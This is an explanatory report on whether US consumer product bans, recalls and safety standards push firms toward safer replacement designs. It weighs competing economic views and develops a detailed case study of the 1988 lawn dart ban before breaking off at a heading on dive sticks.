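# Do consumer product bans lead firms to design safer replacements?

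## Bans, recalls and safety standards, and what counts as a safer replacement

A consumer product ban makes it illegal to sell a particular kind of product, usually because it has injured or killed people. The United States has banned lawn darts (heavy pointed darts for a garden game) and inclined sleepers, which hold a baby at a slope. After a ban, a firm may design a safer version, stop making that kind of product, or bring out something similar that the rule does not cover. Which of these to expect is an empirical question. Lawmakers now face it for artificial intelligence too, as they consider rules that would let companies sell AI products only under stated safety conditions.

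A withdrawal is any removal of a product from sale, whoever decides on it, and a ban is one form of withdrawal. A safer replacement is a product that serves the same purpose as the withdrawn one and causes less harm in actual use. A crib that passes a laboratory test but collapses after parents assemble it wrongly is not a safer replacement, and neither is a harmless object that nobody would use for the old purpose.

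Withdrawal matters so much in the United States because products face few safety checks before sale. Companies can generally put a new household product on the market with no prior safety review, and most such products have no mandatory standard, according to *Consumer Product Safety*, a policy brief from the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports. Yet in the organisation's 2023 survey of 2,089 adults, 99% expected manufacturers to design and test products for safety before selling them. The brief also gives the government's latest estimates of about 60,000 deaths and 38 million medically treated injuries a year linked to consumer products. These include cases where the product was not defective, such as a fall on a sound staircase.

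### Who decides

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which the US Congress created through the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), has authority over most products people use at home, at school or for recreation. Congress excluded tobacco, cars, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics, food and several other categories that have their own regulators.

The 1972 text provides for five commissioners, whom the president may remove only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In practice, that protection no longer holds. President Trump fired three commissioners in May 2025, an appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, and a federal judge has now closed the case, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). The commission regained a quorum only on 8 September 2026, when the second of two new members took office.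 In CPSC's announcement, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), the acting chairman spoke of "unprecedented enforcement results". Former staff fear that the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). Which account is right matters for any recent case, because a firm has little reason to redesign a product if nobody enforces the ban.

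The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, and medical devices. A company needs a written order from the FDA before selling a new tobacco product, and the FDA considers whether selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account both users and non-users (FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*). Medical devices fall into three classes according to how much control they need. Class I devices, such as examination gloves, need only general controls, while class III devices need premarket approval (FDA's *Medical Devices; Class I Surgeon's and Patient Examination Gloves*, 2021).

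### How a product leaves the market

In a ban, the government describes a product and forbids everyone to sell it. The CPSC may do this only where it finds that no feasible safety standard would protect the public. The FDA can ban a medical device if a change of labelling would not correct its risk, but it rarely does. Before 2016 it had banned only prosthetic hair fibres (FDA's *Medical Device Bans*). Legislators can also ban products themselves. Congress banned inclined sleepers and padded crib bumpers through the Safe Sleep for Babies Act (CPSC's *Durable Infant or Toddler Products*), after Maryland, Ohio, New York and Chicago had acted against bumpers.

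A ban on sale does not remove the units already in people's homes. To address this, the CPSC adopted rules in 1974 that made manufacturers buy back banned products at full price. It rejected a proposal to let manufacturers repair or replace the goods instead, because it thought this would slow their removal. One commissioner, Newman, added that the rules would "discourage manufacturers from manufacturing unsafe products to begin with". This was an early prediction that withdrawing products would improve design, and the commission did not yet have results to support it.

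A recall removes a particular product already sold. A maker, importer or shop that learns of a defect which could create a substantial hazard must inform the CPSC immediately. After a hearing, the CPSC may order the firm to repair the product, replace it with an equivalent one that lacks the defect, or refund the price. Repair and replacement require someone to develop a version without the defect, whereas a refund does not. Congress also told the commission to consider whether a repair or replacement changes the product's "intended functionality". For example, a repair kit that locks a folding chair permanently open stops the hinge from pinching fingers, but the chair no longer folds.

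Firms also act without an order. A manufacturer can agree on a voluntary recall with the CPSC, after which nobody may legally sell the product, as with an ordered recall. It can also quietly stop production, but then second-hand units remain legal to resell and the firm gives other manufacturers no information about what went wrong.

A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date. Unlike a permanent ban, it gives firms a reason to keep working on the product, because they know when the market will reopen. But firms can also just wait for the moratorium to end.

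A regulator can refuse premarket authorization only for products that need it. A refusal can still affect products already on sale, because e-cigarettes reached the market before the FDA began to review them. When the FDA issued its first refusals, for about 55,000 flavoured products from three companies, the companies had to withdraw any already on the market or risk enforcement. The burden of proof also differs, since the CPSC has to show that a household product's risk is unreasonable before banning it, while an e-cigarette company has to show that its own product should be allowed on sale.

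### Performance standards, ASTM and the 2008 Act

Regulators who want to make a product safer rather than just remove it from the market can use a performance standard, which states the test a product must pass and leaves the design to the maker. In effect, it bans only the designs that fail. However, Congress requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary industry standard instead if that standard would reduce the risk enough and most firms would probably follow it.

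Many of those voluntary standards come from ASTM International, a private body that has written technical standards since 1898. Its consumer products committee, F15, was formed in 1973 at the CPSC's request and has more than 1,000 members and over 100 standards. Manufacturers sit on it beside consumer advocates, health professionals and regulators, and CPSC staff attend its meetings, according to ASTM International's *F15 Fact Sheet* (2019). The people who know a product best therefore help write its tests, but they include the firms that will have to pass them.

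A run of recalls led Congress to pass the *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* in 2008 (Earls, ASTM). Consumer advocates faulted the industry's voluntary standards. Rachel Weintraub of the Consumer Federation of America wrote in *The Groundbreaking Impact of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* (2018) that these standards "were not protecting children", and pointed to millions of recalled cribs. The act required the CPSC to replace the voluntary standards for "durable infant or toddler products", such as cribs, high chairs, strollers, walkers and swings, with mandatory rules that were substantially the same or stricter. It had to cover at least two product types every six months, and has since issued more than twenty such rules (CPSC, *Third Party Testing of Children's Products*).

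ASTM kept considerable influence under the new system. When it revises one of these standards, the revision becomes binding after 180 days unless the CPSC objects within 90 days that the change does not improve safety. The new system also requires makers to have an accredited outside laboratory test samples of any children's product covered by a safety rule before they sell it, and again after any material change in the design.

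A safety standard normally applies only to goods made after it takes effect, so older units stay in use for years. Congress made an exception for cribs, barring shops, hotels and child-care centres from selling or providing non-compliant ones, new or used.

Firms can also dispute whether a product belongs to a regulated category. In NCLA's *Heroes Technology v. CPSC Opposed Motion for Stay Pending Review* (2025), the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal advocacy group representing a firm, argued that the firm's infant support cushions are not durable infant or toddler products, and that the CPSC therefore had no power to regulate them under the 2008 procedure for such products. The motion presents only one side's case, but the firm had reason to litigate because the category determines which rules a product must meet.

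### What can follow a withdrawal

Six things can happen after a product is withdrawn, often several at once. Whichever occur, a new model on sale is not proof of a safer replacement.

The same firm may redesign its product. The FDA refused Juul Labs permission to sell its e-cigarette in June 2022, then authorized that device in July 2025 and a newer model, JUUL2, in August 2026. Juul therefore did not need the new model to get back on sale. When the FDA authorizes a product, it is forecasting harm that it cannot yet measure.

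The safer design may come from a rival firm, sometimes before the ban. Shacat (2016) reported in *FDA Proposes Ban on Powdered Medical Gloves* that when the FDA proposed the ban in 2016, hospitals could already choose among many powder-free gloves and the agency expected no shortage. The ban moved the remaining buyers to powder-free gloves. It cannot have prompted a design that already existed, though petitions for a ban went back to 2008 and the threat of one may have helped. Some commenters on the rule saw drawbacks in the replacement, telling the FDA (2016) that powder made gloves easier to put on and gave a better sense of touch.

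Exit means that the maker stops selling that kind of product and offers no replacement. For example, a company that stops making padded crib bumpers might start selling crib sheets, which are new and harmless but do not replace the bumpers. Exit may be the best result in this case, because babies sleep more safely without bumpers.

Whether a ban moves people to safer products depends on what buyers switch to. Someone who can no longer buy a flavoured e-cigarette may switch to a tobacco-flavoured one or to cigarettes, and any cigarette brand that was on the market on 15 February 2007 and has not changed since needs no authorization. Counting new e-cigarette models does not show how many customers switched to cigarettes.

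In relabelling, a firm sells nearly the same product under a name or stated use that the rule does not cover. The law leaves some room for this. When the CPSC decides whether something is a children's product, it must consider the maker's statement of its intended use, if that statement is reasonable, along with the packaging, the advertising and whether consumers commonly see it as meant for children. A play set reissued in a box marked "for adults" may look like a new product and still expose children to the same small parts.

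Finally, recalled and unsafe products reappear illegally on online marketplaces, according to stakeholders consulted by Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues (2021) in a study of EU product safety law for the European Commission. A listing that looks new may therefore be for the recalled model.

### Three questions for every case

To tell these outcomes apart, it helps to put the same three questions to each withdrawal:

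1. Did a new design appear?
2. Who made it?
3. Did injuries fall by more than they would have anyway?

Catalogues, recall notices and company announcements usually show who designed the replacement, which helps explain how the withdrawal led to it. If the firm that lost its product comes back with a better one, the withdrawal probably pushed the firm to design it. If a competitor already had the better design in stock, the withdrawal made room for it in the market.

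The last question is hard to answer because injuries rise and fall for many reasons. Crib injuries, for example, can fall because fewer babies are born. Regulators also tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been closer to normal even without their action. Reporting methods change too. The 2008 Act led to SaferProducts.gov, a public website where anyone can report a hazard, so a jump in reports after it opened doesn't necessarily mean that products got worse.

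The usual remedy is a comparison group: similar products that the rule did not touch, over the same years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that injuries from a banned product fall from 1,000 a year to 600, while injuries from comparable products outside the ban fall from 1,000 to 750. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference between the two changes:

(600 − 1,000) − (750 − 1,000) = −150

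The ban therefore prevented about 150 injuries a year, and the other 250 would have gone away without it. This holds only if injuries in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Nobody can prove that, but researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years. The estimate also has to include injuries from substitutes. If buyers switched to another product and injuries from that one rose by 100 a year, the net reduction is 50. Counting injuries by product name would miss this increase. It would also miss relabelling, because injuries from a relabelled product no longer appear in the old category.

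Without a comparison of this kind, claims of success are hard to judge. The CPSC says its work has "contributed to a decline in injuries" over more than fifty years. That may well be true, but the decline alone does not show how much the agency contributed.

Comparing how often firms redesign banned products with how often they redesign products subject to a performance standard does not isolate the effect of a ban. The CPSC can ban a product only if it believes no feasible standard could make it safe, so banned products were harder to fix from the start. Because of this selection effect, redesign would be rarer after bans than under standards even if the choice between a ban and a standard made no difference to what firms do.

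## Four views of what a ban does to product design

People who work on product safety have argued since the 1970s about what firms do once they can no longer sell a dangerous product. Some expect a ban to push firms to design something safer. Others expect firms to give up and buyers to switch to something no safer. A third view is that firms redesign only when they know what would let them back on the market, so a ban alone does little. A fourth is that a product can disappear for good and leave people safer. One person can hold several of these views about different products. Robert Adler, who ran the CPSC as acting chairman from 2019 to 2021, wants regulators to get most dangerous products fixed, but he thinks lawn darts could not be fixed.

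### Bans force firms to design something safer

A firm with a profitable product has little reason to replace it. A new design costs money, may fail, and may take sales from the old one. A ban ends the old product's profits, so the firm has to find something else to sell or lose the business. Writers on environmental law call a rule *technology-forcing* to the extent that it pushes industry to develop technology it does not yet have.

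In *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985) reviewed ten American health and environmental rules to see which led firms to innovate. They distinguished innovation, the first commercial success of a new idea, from diffusion, the adoption of something that already exists. Strictness mattered most. Firms rarely responded inventively to mild rules, and they were most inventive when existing technology could not satisfy the rule.

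The replacements for PCBs and for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol cans came from firms that had not made the banned chemicals. PCBs are toxic chemicals that were used as insulating fluids in electrical equipment. Monsanto, the only American maker, tried a more biodegradable mixture, then announced in 1976 that it would close its plant. The federal ban took effect in 1979. Dow Corning and General Electric each developed a silicone fluid for transformers, and other firms developed four substitutes for use in capacitors. The capacitor fluids caught fire more easily than PCBs, so manufacturers added a pressure switch to prevent explosions. CFCs, which threaten the ozone layer, were banned from aerosol cans in 1978. Firms outside the chemical industry brought out a pump that needed no propellant and cost less.

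Bans on mercury and lead in paint produced almost no invention, because paint makers already had other ingredients they could use. The new paints were a little worse, since oil-based paint was less durable without mercury and lead-free driers worked poorly in cold or humid weather. But the poison was gone, and households with small children benefit equally whether the substitute is old or new.

A weak rule can even hold invention back. The US workplace safety regulator limited asbestos in factory air to 2 fibres per cubic centimetre, and firms met the limit with pollution equipment they could already buy. Ashford and colleagues thought a limit of 0.1, the lowest detectable level, would have driven firms to replace asbestos. Sweden banned asbestos in many uses, and several substitutes appeared there, many of them developed by American firms.

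Firms often respond to a ban before it takes effect. The government began monitoring PCBs in 1968, about a decade before the ban, and Monsanto and other chemical companies started looking for substitutes in the meantime. A count of new designs that starts on the day a ban takes effect will miss this earlier work.

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, went further in a 1991 essay and argued that strict environmental rules can pay for themselves. The idea had a long history, but according to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), Porter brought it into mainstream business and policy debate. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) gave the full argument, which is that properly designed environmental standards can trigger innovation that partly, or more than fully, offsets the cost of complying.

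Economists objected that if such improvements were profitable, firms would already have made them. Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have limited attention and poor information, so they miss many profitable improvements. Nearly 80% of the projects that firms reported under a voluntary federal lighting programme paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not carried them out before joining. A strict rule draws managers' attention to a neglected problem and stops rivals from gaining an advantage by ignoring it. When Raytheon, an electronics company, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with CFCs, its scientists at first thought this was impossible, but they then found a reusable cleaner that cut costs and raised average quality.

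Cars are the other popular example. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president at Ford, warned that the 1970 Clean Air Act would halt American car production, but it did not. A history published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) describes how emissions rules forced carmakers to start working on a problem they would probably have ignored. Their engineers then kept working on it through the 1980s and 1990s, using computers to control combustion.

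Consumer safety is a harder case for Porter's argument than pollution. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that cuts it may save money, but a crib maker saves no material by preventing a strangulation. It benefits only from fewer lawsuits and a better reputation, and only if courts and customers trace the injury to the product.

At the CPSC, belief in redesign grew out of frustration with warnings. Former commissioner David Pittle said that "it is far easier to redesign products than it is to redesign consumers". Adler quotes him in The Regulatory Review's *Reflections of an Unapologetic Safety Regulator* (2022) and gives the example of a federal seat-belt campaign in the early 1980s, which cost millions of dollars and raised use from about 11% to 14%. Redesign protects people even if they never notice it. Children no longer suffocate in refrigerators, for example, because the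 doors now open from the inside. But these examples come mainly from design requirements. They are evidence that firms can build safer products when the government demands it, and weaker evidence of what firms do when the government only orders them to stop selling.

Much of the evidence for technology forcing also comes from cases that researchers chose knowing how they had turned out, which favors bans that led to inventions. Ashford and colleagues called their own factual summaries "somewhat subjective and impressionistic", and Porter and van der Linde conceded that no list of examples could replace careful testing across many industries. Injury trends are also hard to interpret. Adler points to an 80% fall in crib deaths and an 88% fall in baby walker injuries over the CPSC's lifetime. A generally friendly post on Conversable Economist, an economics blog, noted that lawsuits and firms'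 concern for their reputations could in theory have caused the same declines without the agency.

Firms can also comply in a harmful way. When the CPSC required less flammable sleepwear for children, manufacturers turned to potentially toxic flame retardants. Adler counts this among the agency's failures.

### Bans lead to exit and harmful substitution

The economist W. Kip Viscusi doubted that the CPSC's rules had achieved much. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), he examined national accident figures and the agency's own injury data and found no clear-cut benefit from its actions. Any benefit was too small to estimate reliably.

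Viscusi's best-known example is the child-resistant cap, which the FDA required on aspirin and some other drugs from 1972. He explained in *The Lulling Effect* that such caps work only if children do not come into more contact with the bottles, and that parents who find the caps a nuisance may leave them off. He found no downward shift in poisoning rates for the capped products, while poisonings from related products without caps rose. He concluded that parents had been lulled into taking less care. A cap requirement is a design rule, not a ban, but the same reasoning applies to bans. If people believe that the government removes everything dangerous, they may trust the products still on sale too much.

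The CPSC disputes this account. Its chairman said in *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) that the caps may have saved about 700 children. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency, later estimated that they prevented 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992, according to Packaging World's *CR packaging matters*. That left deaths 45% below the number he projected without the caps. Rodgers counted deaths and Viscusi looked at poisoning rates, so their findings do not directly contradict each other, but both depend on a guess about what would have happened without the rule.

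Viscusi argues more broadly that markets already push firms towards safety. Writing in *Regulation* (2002), a magazine of the Cato Institute, Viscusi and Ted Gayer noted that workers in jobs of average risk receive about $600 more for bearing an extra 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death, so 10,000 such workers together receive about $6 million for one expected death. Buyers similarly pay more for cars they consider safer. If customers and courts already punish the maker of a dangerous product, the firm may be working on a better one, and a ban could end the business before the work is finished. Viscusi and Gayer want the government to act where people do not know the risk, and then to set flexible goals. They also think regulators overestimate what a restriction will achieve because they plan for the worst case instead of the expected one.

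The Pacific Legal Foundation, a non-profit law firm that sues the government over regulation, applies similar arguments to baby products in *Paternalism and Product Safety*. It has taken up the case of Leachco, which sold 180,000 Podster infant loungers from 2009. The CPSC associated three deaths with the lounger and demanded a recall with refunds. Leachco's labels warned against the uses that led to the deaths. An administrative law judge sided with the company in 2024, and the agency's enforcement lawyers appealed. The foundation warns that if loungers are taken off the market, caregivers may turn to ordinary pillows and blankets, which aren't designed for infants.

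The foundation adds that regulation weighs most on small firms. In one study it cites, a 10% increase in an industry's regulation was associated with 0.5% fewer firms and 0.6% less employment in small ones. Fewer firms would mean less competition to improve products. These effects are modest and concern regulation of every kind, so they are weak evidence about bans in particular. The foundation's point about blame is stronger. An agency that leaves a product on sale will face scrutiny if a baby then dies, but hardly anyone blames it for a useful product that never appeared.

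The two camps also disagree about what counts as a product's fault. Pacific Legal Foundation attributes an average of 82% of crib-related deaths between 2002 and 2021 to misuse, such as adding soft bedding, and the rest to defects. It concludes that the CPSC should spend more on educating parents. Adler thinks designers should plan for predictable behaviour, whoever is to blame: "Product liability affixes blame. Product safety fixes products." The foundation's figures also fit his side, since the share of crib deaths due to defects fell from 38% in 2004–2006 to 9% in 2019–2021, as one would expect if the cribs themselves had improved.

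The loss of products to bans is real but very hard to measure, because nobody can count inventions that never happened. The foundation's argument about the Podster depends on its prediction of what parents would do without a lounger. Leaving a product alone also has real costs. Adler puts the annual cost of deaths and injuries involving consumer products at about a trillion dollars, and argues that safety rules mostly change who pays it. Industry forecasts of compliance costs are also often too high. Porter and van der Linde cite a study of pulp and paper mills in which compliance cost $4.00 to $5.50 a ton, against an industry estimate of $16.40. They blame such errors partly on forecasters who assume that nobody will invent anything.

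### The conditions for return do the work

A firm that wants to replace a banned product with a better one needs to know what counts as better, who will decide, and whether the decision will last. A ban alone gives the firm a reason to stop selling the old product but none of this information.

Much of the support for this view comes from people who believe in technology forcing. Porter and van der Linde reject the idea that any strict rule will work. They want regulators to set goals and let industry choose the method, to encourage continuous improvement instead of locking in one technology, and to minimize uncertainty, for example by committing to keep a standard for five years. Ashford and colleagues warned that firms will fall back on low-risk existing technology if they fear a new one won't be needed. They also opposed complete certainty, because firms would then do the minimum.

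In the United States, the Department of Transportation mandated airbags in 1969, and the 1970 Clean Air Act required much cleaner exhausts by 1975. Carmakers adopted catalytic converters to clean exhaust gases, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) attributes the gap to politics and how the government carried out each mandate, rather than to the cost or complexity of the devices. The car safety agency's wider record is consistent with this explanation. Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that Congress created the agency largely to force new technology, but that after major defeats in court, the agency had mostly replaced rulemaking with recalls by the mid-1980s.

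Expectations also mattered under the Clean Air Act. *Regulator credibility* summarises Gerard and Lave's finding that General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emissions technology, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the government would enforce the law. Such doubts were reasonable, since a federal appeals court recognised in a 1973 case about when carmakers had to comply that the government would probably relax the standard for everyone if one big carmaker missed the deadline. Ford, which was ahead of its rivals, would then have tooled up for a tougher standard than it needed to meet.

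Published conditions can be wrong, however. Regulators have to write them before they know what firms might invent, and a firm that designs a product to pass the test may neglect hazards the test doesn't cover, as happened with the sleepwear. Conditions also take time to write. By Adler's count in The Regulatory Review, the CPSC issued roughly 24 safety rules between 1973 and 1981. Congress then added procedures, and the agency issued only 10 more rules under them in the next 40 years. A firm that needs a new standard to return to the market could go out of business waiting.

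### Exit can be the right result

Some products cannot be made safe, or not in a form anyone would still want. Adler's example is the metal-tipped lawn dart, which the CPSC banned in 1988. Its makers relied on warnings and blamed careless users, but no warning could stop a stray throw or keep a child from running into its path. On this view, the purpose of a ban is to reduce injuries, so it succeeds if the makers quit and their customers take up a safer game, even if no one designs a replacement.

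A ban can also be cheap. Viscusi and Gayer's cost table in *Regulation* lists the CPSC's 1980 ban on unvented space heaters among the least expensive rules, at about $100,000 per life saved. The same table puts a federal asbestos ban at $329 million, after an adjustment for years of life lost. Viscusi and Gayer think safety rules have largely disappointed, yet they count one ban as a bargain, so the case for or against forcing a product off the market has to be made product by product.

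A subtler argument for banning the worst products is that it helps to sell the others. Wickelgren (2023), in *The effect of consumer inferences on privacy regulation when information is costly*, modelled buyers who do not know how risky a product is and must spend time or money to find out. In a later version that also covers health risks, Wickelgren showed that if the worst possible harm is large enough, banning high-harm products can be worthwhile mainly because it reassures people about the rest.

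Suppose a gadget is worth 10 to a buyer and comes in three equally common versions, with harms of 2, 6 and 30. The average harm is about 12.7, so a buyer who cannot tell the versions apart buys none of them. If the government bans the version with a harm of 30, the average falls to 4 and people start buying.

Viscusi worried about this same inference, but here it can help consumers. People trust the products that remain on sale, and whether that trust is good for them depends on how well the government chooses which products to ban. In Wickelgren's theoretical model, bans do not always become more attractive as the cost of information rises. In some cases a ban is best only when that cost is moderate.

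The main objection to declaring a product unfixable is that regulators judge by the designs they know. Raytheon's own scientists were wrong about CFCs, even though they knew their process better than any outsider. Banning a whole kind of product also removes the market that would reward anyone who solved the problem. Careful users lose something they enjoyed, though that loss matters less when the victims are children or bystanders, who never agreed to the risk.

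### How a firm chooses between redesign, exit and evasion

A simple model puts these arguments side by side. After a ban, a firm can redesign its product, exit, or evade the rule by selling the old product illegally or relabelling it. Let *q* be the chance that the regulator accepts the redesign, *V* the profit if it does, and *C* the cost of the design work. Redesign is then worth

*q* × *V* − *C*

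on average, and exit is worth zero. The firm redesigns when this figure is greater than both zero and the expected profit from evasion.

In a constructed example, *V* is 15 and *C* is 6. Evasion costs 1 to set up, earns 8 if the firm is not caught and loses 3 if it is. If the authorities catch half of evaders, evasion is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 1.5. If they catch 90%, it is worth 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 3 − 1 = −2.9.

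| Situation | Redesign | Evasion | Exit | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear way back (*q* = 0.9), half of evaders caught | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Redesign |
| Doubtful way back (*q* = 0.4), half caught | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | Evasion |
| Flat ban (*q* = 0), half caught | −6 | 1.5 | 0 | Evasion |
| Flat ban (*q* = 0), 90% caught | −6 | −2.9 | 0 | Exit |

Under a flat ban, tougher enforcement leads firms that would have evaded the ban to leave the market rather than redesign, because enforcement can't make a forbidden design profitable. Tougher enforcement can encourage redesign if redesigned products have some way back onto the market. At *q* = 0.45, redesign is worth 0.75, which is less than evasion is worth when half of evaders get away with it, but more when only a tenth do. With these numbers, redesign is profitable only if *q* is above 0.4, however strict the enforcement.

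This gives some support to people who stress the conditions for return, but it does not make the ban redundant. Suppose the firm could have kept selling the old product for a profit of 10. A clear way back to the market makes redesign worth only 7.5, so the firm would keep the old product unless a ban removed that option.

Porter would say that managers overestimate *C* and overlook part of *V*. The Pacific Legal Foundation would say that *C* may be larger than *V* for a small firm. A firm acts on its own estimate of the odds, so Chrysler's doubts about enforcement could matter whether or not they were right.

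The model leaves out new firms, which have no old product to protect and may win customers who can no longer buy the banned product, as the makers of the spray pump did. It also leaves out injuries, and a firm's most profitable choice may be good or bad for its customers.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether a safe design exists. Manufacturers could remove CFCs from spray cans and still have a working spray, but the weight and point that made lawn darts dangerous also made them work. Most products fall between these cases. The answer also depends on whether a design must be safe for a tired parent who ignores the label or only for one who follows it.

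How a ban defines what it covers matters as much. A ban on an ingredient or mechanism leaves the rest of the product open to redesign, so *q* can still be high. A ban on everything that serves a given purpose sets *q* at zero. A ban that relies on a product's name or stated use encourages firms to relabel their products, which is the cheapest way to evade it.

Whether a product's exit from the market is good or bad depends on what its buyers do next. People who think some products should disappear assume that former buyers will do without or choose something milder, while the Pacific Legal Foundation assumes that they will improvise with something worse. Injury data can test both assumptions.

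Finally, the views differ over how much it matters whether a ban sets conditions for returning a product to the market. If bans alone lead firms to redesign, safer versions should follow flat bans about as often as they follow bans with published conditions, at least for products that can be fixed. If redesign depends on the conditions, it should occur mostly where firms knew which test they had to pass and believed that the regulator would hold their rivals to it.

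## Whether a safe version was possible: lawn darts and drop-side cribs

A firm can redesign a product only if a safer design would still do the job. Lawn darts are the standard example of a product for which nobody has found one. By contrast, makers of drop-side cribs, whose front rail slid down so that a parent could reach the baby, already knew other ways to build a crib. The CPSC regulated both products, as well as dive sticks, a pool toy that it banned in one form and left on sale in another.

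### Eighteen years of lawn darts for adults only

According to CPSC's 1987 warning *Lawn Darts Can Cause Serious or Fatal Head Injuries and Death*, a lawn dart set usually had four darts and two plastic rings, and players threw the darts underhand at the rings. The typical dart was about a foot long, weighed between a quarter pound and half a pound, and ended in a metal shaft about a quarter of an inch thick.

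The US government first tried to ban lawn darts in 1970. The FDA, which handled dangerous toys before the CPSC existed, proposed an absolute ban but compromised after a petition. It let makers keep selling the darts to adults as a game of skill, with a warning label, but barred toy shops and toy departments from stocking them. R.B. Jarts, a company in South Glens Falls, New York, had no business other than lawn darts and related equipment, according to Judge Friendly of a federal appeals court. The company went to court the day the FDA filed the regulation, seeking to have part of it suspended.

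The 1970 conditions covered packaging and retail sale but did not require makers to change the dart, and children continued to be hurt. In the CPSC's May 1988 announcement of its decision to pursue a full ban, Commissioner Anne Graham reported about 6,100 emergency-room visits between January 1978 and December 1986. That is about 680 a year, close to the 670 a year that staff estimated for the final rule, so the agency was not reacting to a single unusually bad year.

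CPSC's *Ban of Hazardous Lawn Darts* (1988) reports that about 57% of lawn dart injuries were to the head, face, eye or ear. More than three quarters of the victims were under 15, half were under 10, and about 25 people a year were hospitalized. Annual sales were 1 to 1.5 million units. Lawn darts had killed at least three children, aged 4, 7 and 13, since 1970. The seven-year-old was Michelle Snow, whose father David campaigned for a nationwide ban after her death in 1987, according to Mental Floss' *How One Grieving Father Got Lawn Darts Banned*.

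The conditions on selling lawn darts may have failed partly because nobody enforced them. The Hustle's *Why it’s (thankfully) hard to buy lawn darts* reports that many makers left off the warning label and that a third of the retailers in one survey stocked the darts beside children's games. An admiring profile of Snow by the Giraffe Heroes Project says all 14 manufacturers were marketing the darts illegally by 1987. Commissioner Carol Dawson, who voted against the ban in May 1988, thought the CPSC should exhaust its milder tools first. She wrote that she would never buy such darts herself, but "I am not prepared to make that absolute choice for every other American."

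Better enforcement would probably not have been enough, though, because an adult could legally buy a set and leave it where a child could find it. The CPSC's chairman, Terrence Scanlon, acknowledged that the most recent death had involved no violation of the 1970 rules. The agency's technical staff had concluded that selling the darts only to adults does not keep children from playing with them. In the 25 injury reports that identified who was using the darts, the users were children.

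### What the 1988 ban left legal

The commission tried other measures before banning lawn darts. It asked the industry to improve the labels, stop packaging darts with other games and redesign them. In March 1988 it voted for stricter conditions on their sale over Graham's objection. Later that month the retailer Sears agreed to stop selling them, settling a complaint that it had broken the earlier conditions. The commission then decided that voluntary agreements were not working and adopted the ban by two votes to none, with Dawson abstaining, according to the CPSC's 1988 announcement. That week a dart severely injured a child in Tennessee. The ban took effect on 19 December 1988.

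Under its main statute, the CPSC could ban lawn darts only if no safety standard was feasible. Its staff considered a performance test to identify darts that could pierce a child's skull, but the commission decided that such a test was not feasible. The reason may be that a dart blunt enough to be safe would not stick in the lawn. A blunt end two inches across has 64 times the area of a quarter-inch shaft, so the same force produces 1/64 of the pressure on a skull or on the ground.

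The 1988 lawn dart ban was meant to leave room for safer designs. Scanlon thought "development of a safer lawn dart is desirable" and said the proposal he backed in May would encourage it. Graham had earlier suggested that a firm with a puncture-proof dart could apply for an exemption. *Public Law 100-613* (1988), which ordered the CPSC to end the old exemption within 60 days, made an exception for any dart that the commission found could not cause puncture wounds. The final rule contains no test or application procedure for such darts. It bans "any lawn dart", but it defines a lawn dart as an outdoor device with an elongated tip, made to land tip first, so a dart with a flat or rounded end remains legal.

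Makers could return to the market with a safer dart, and some firms sold one. *The unmitigated terror of lawn darts* (2017), an article in the online magazine Bitter Grounds, describes a Coleman set with flat, soft, weighted ends. Another company, Poof, sold darts with round plastic ends under the old Jarts name. Inventors had also patented safe darts, most of which were never built. Westport Tech Museum's *Lawn Darts* mentions beanbag versions too.

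Players who remembered the original game complained that the new darts bounced, which made scoring hard, and that some fell apart. One person was offering more than $200 for an old set. The blunt darts are a safer replacement for a family that wants something to throw on the lawn, but a poor one for anybody who liked how the old darts stuck where they landed. Buyers would clearly have paid for a harmless dart that sticks, and inventors tried to make one, but nearly thirty years after the ban shops were selling darts that bounced. This is decent evidence that the CPSC judged feasibility correctly.

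A few sellers evaded the ban. From May 2004 to June 2020, a British company, Crown Darts UK, sold nearly 20,000 darts with stainless steel pegs through its website. The CPSC eventually announced a recall, but the company was unable to carry it out, so owners were left to destroy the darts themselves. *Lawn Darts > History*, a page on a hobby site and not a strong source, describes companies that ship the parts separately for buyers to assemble at home. Still, Crown sold only about 1,250 darts a year, roughly a thousandth of annual sales before 1988.

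The ban's effect on injuries is hard to determine. In May 1997 a dart pierced the skull of a seven-year-old boy in Elkhart, Indiana, and CPSC (1997) repeated its advice to destroy old sets, which were still turning up in garages and second-hand shops. The agency still put the number of deaths at three, so it knew of none since the ban. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the ban prevented deaths. At the old rate of three deaths in eighteen years, one would expect about 1.4 more by May 1997, and if such deaths occur at random, there was about a one-in-four chance of seeing none even at that rate.

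The better argument for the ban is that it ended sales of a million or more units a year to American homes. Old sets rust or get thrown away, and Crown replaced only a tiny fraction of them. Some players must have moved to other games, including horseshoes, which the rule expressly exempts, and no doubt some of them got hurt. But it would take a very large number of horseshoe injuries to offset 670 dart injuries a year.

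### Dive sticks, where the fix cost a few cents

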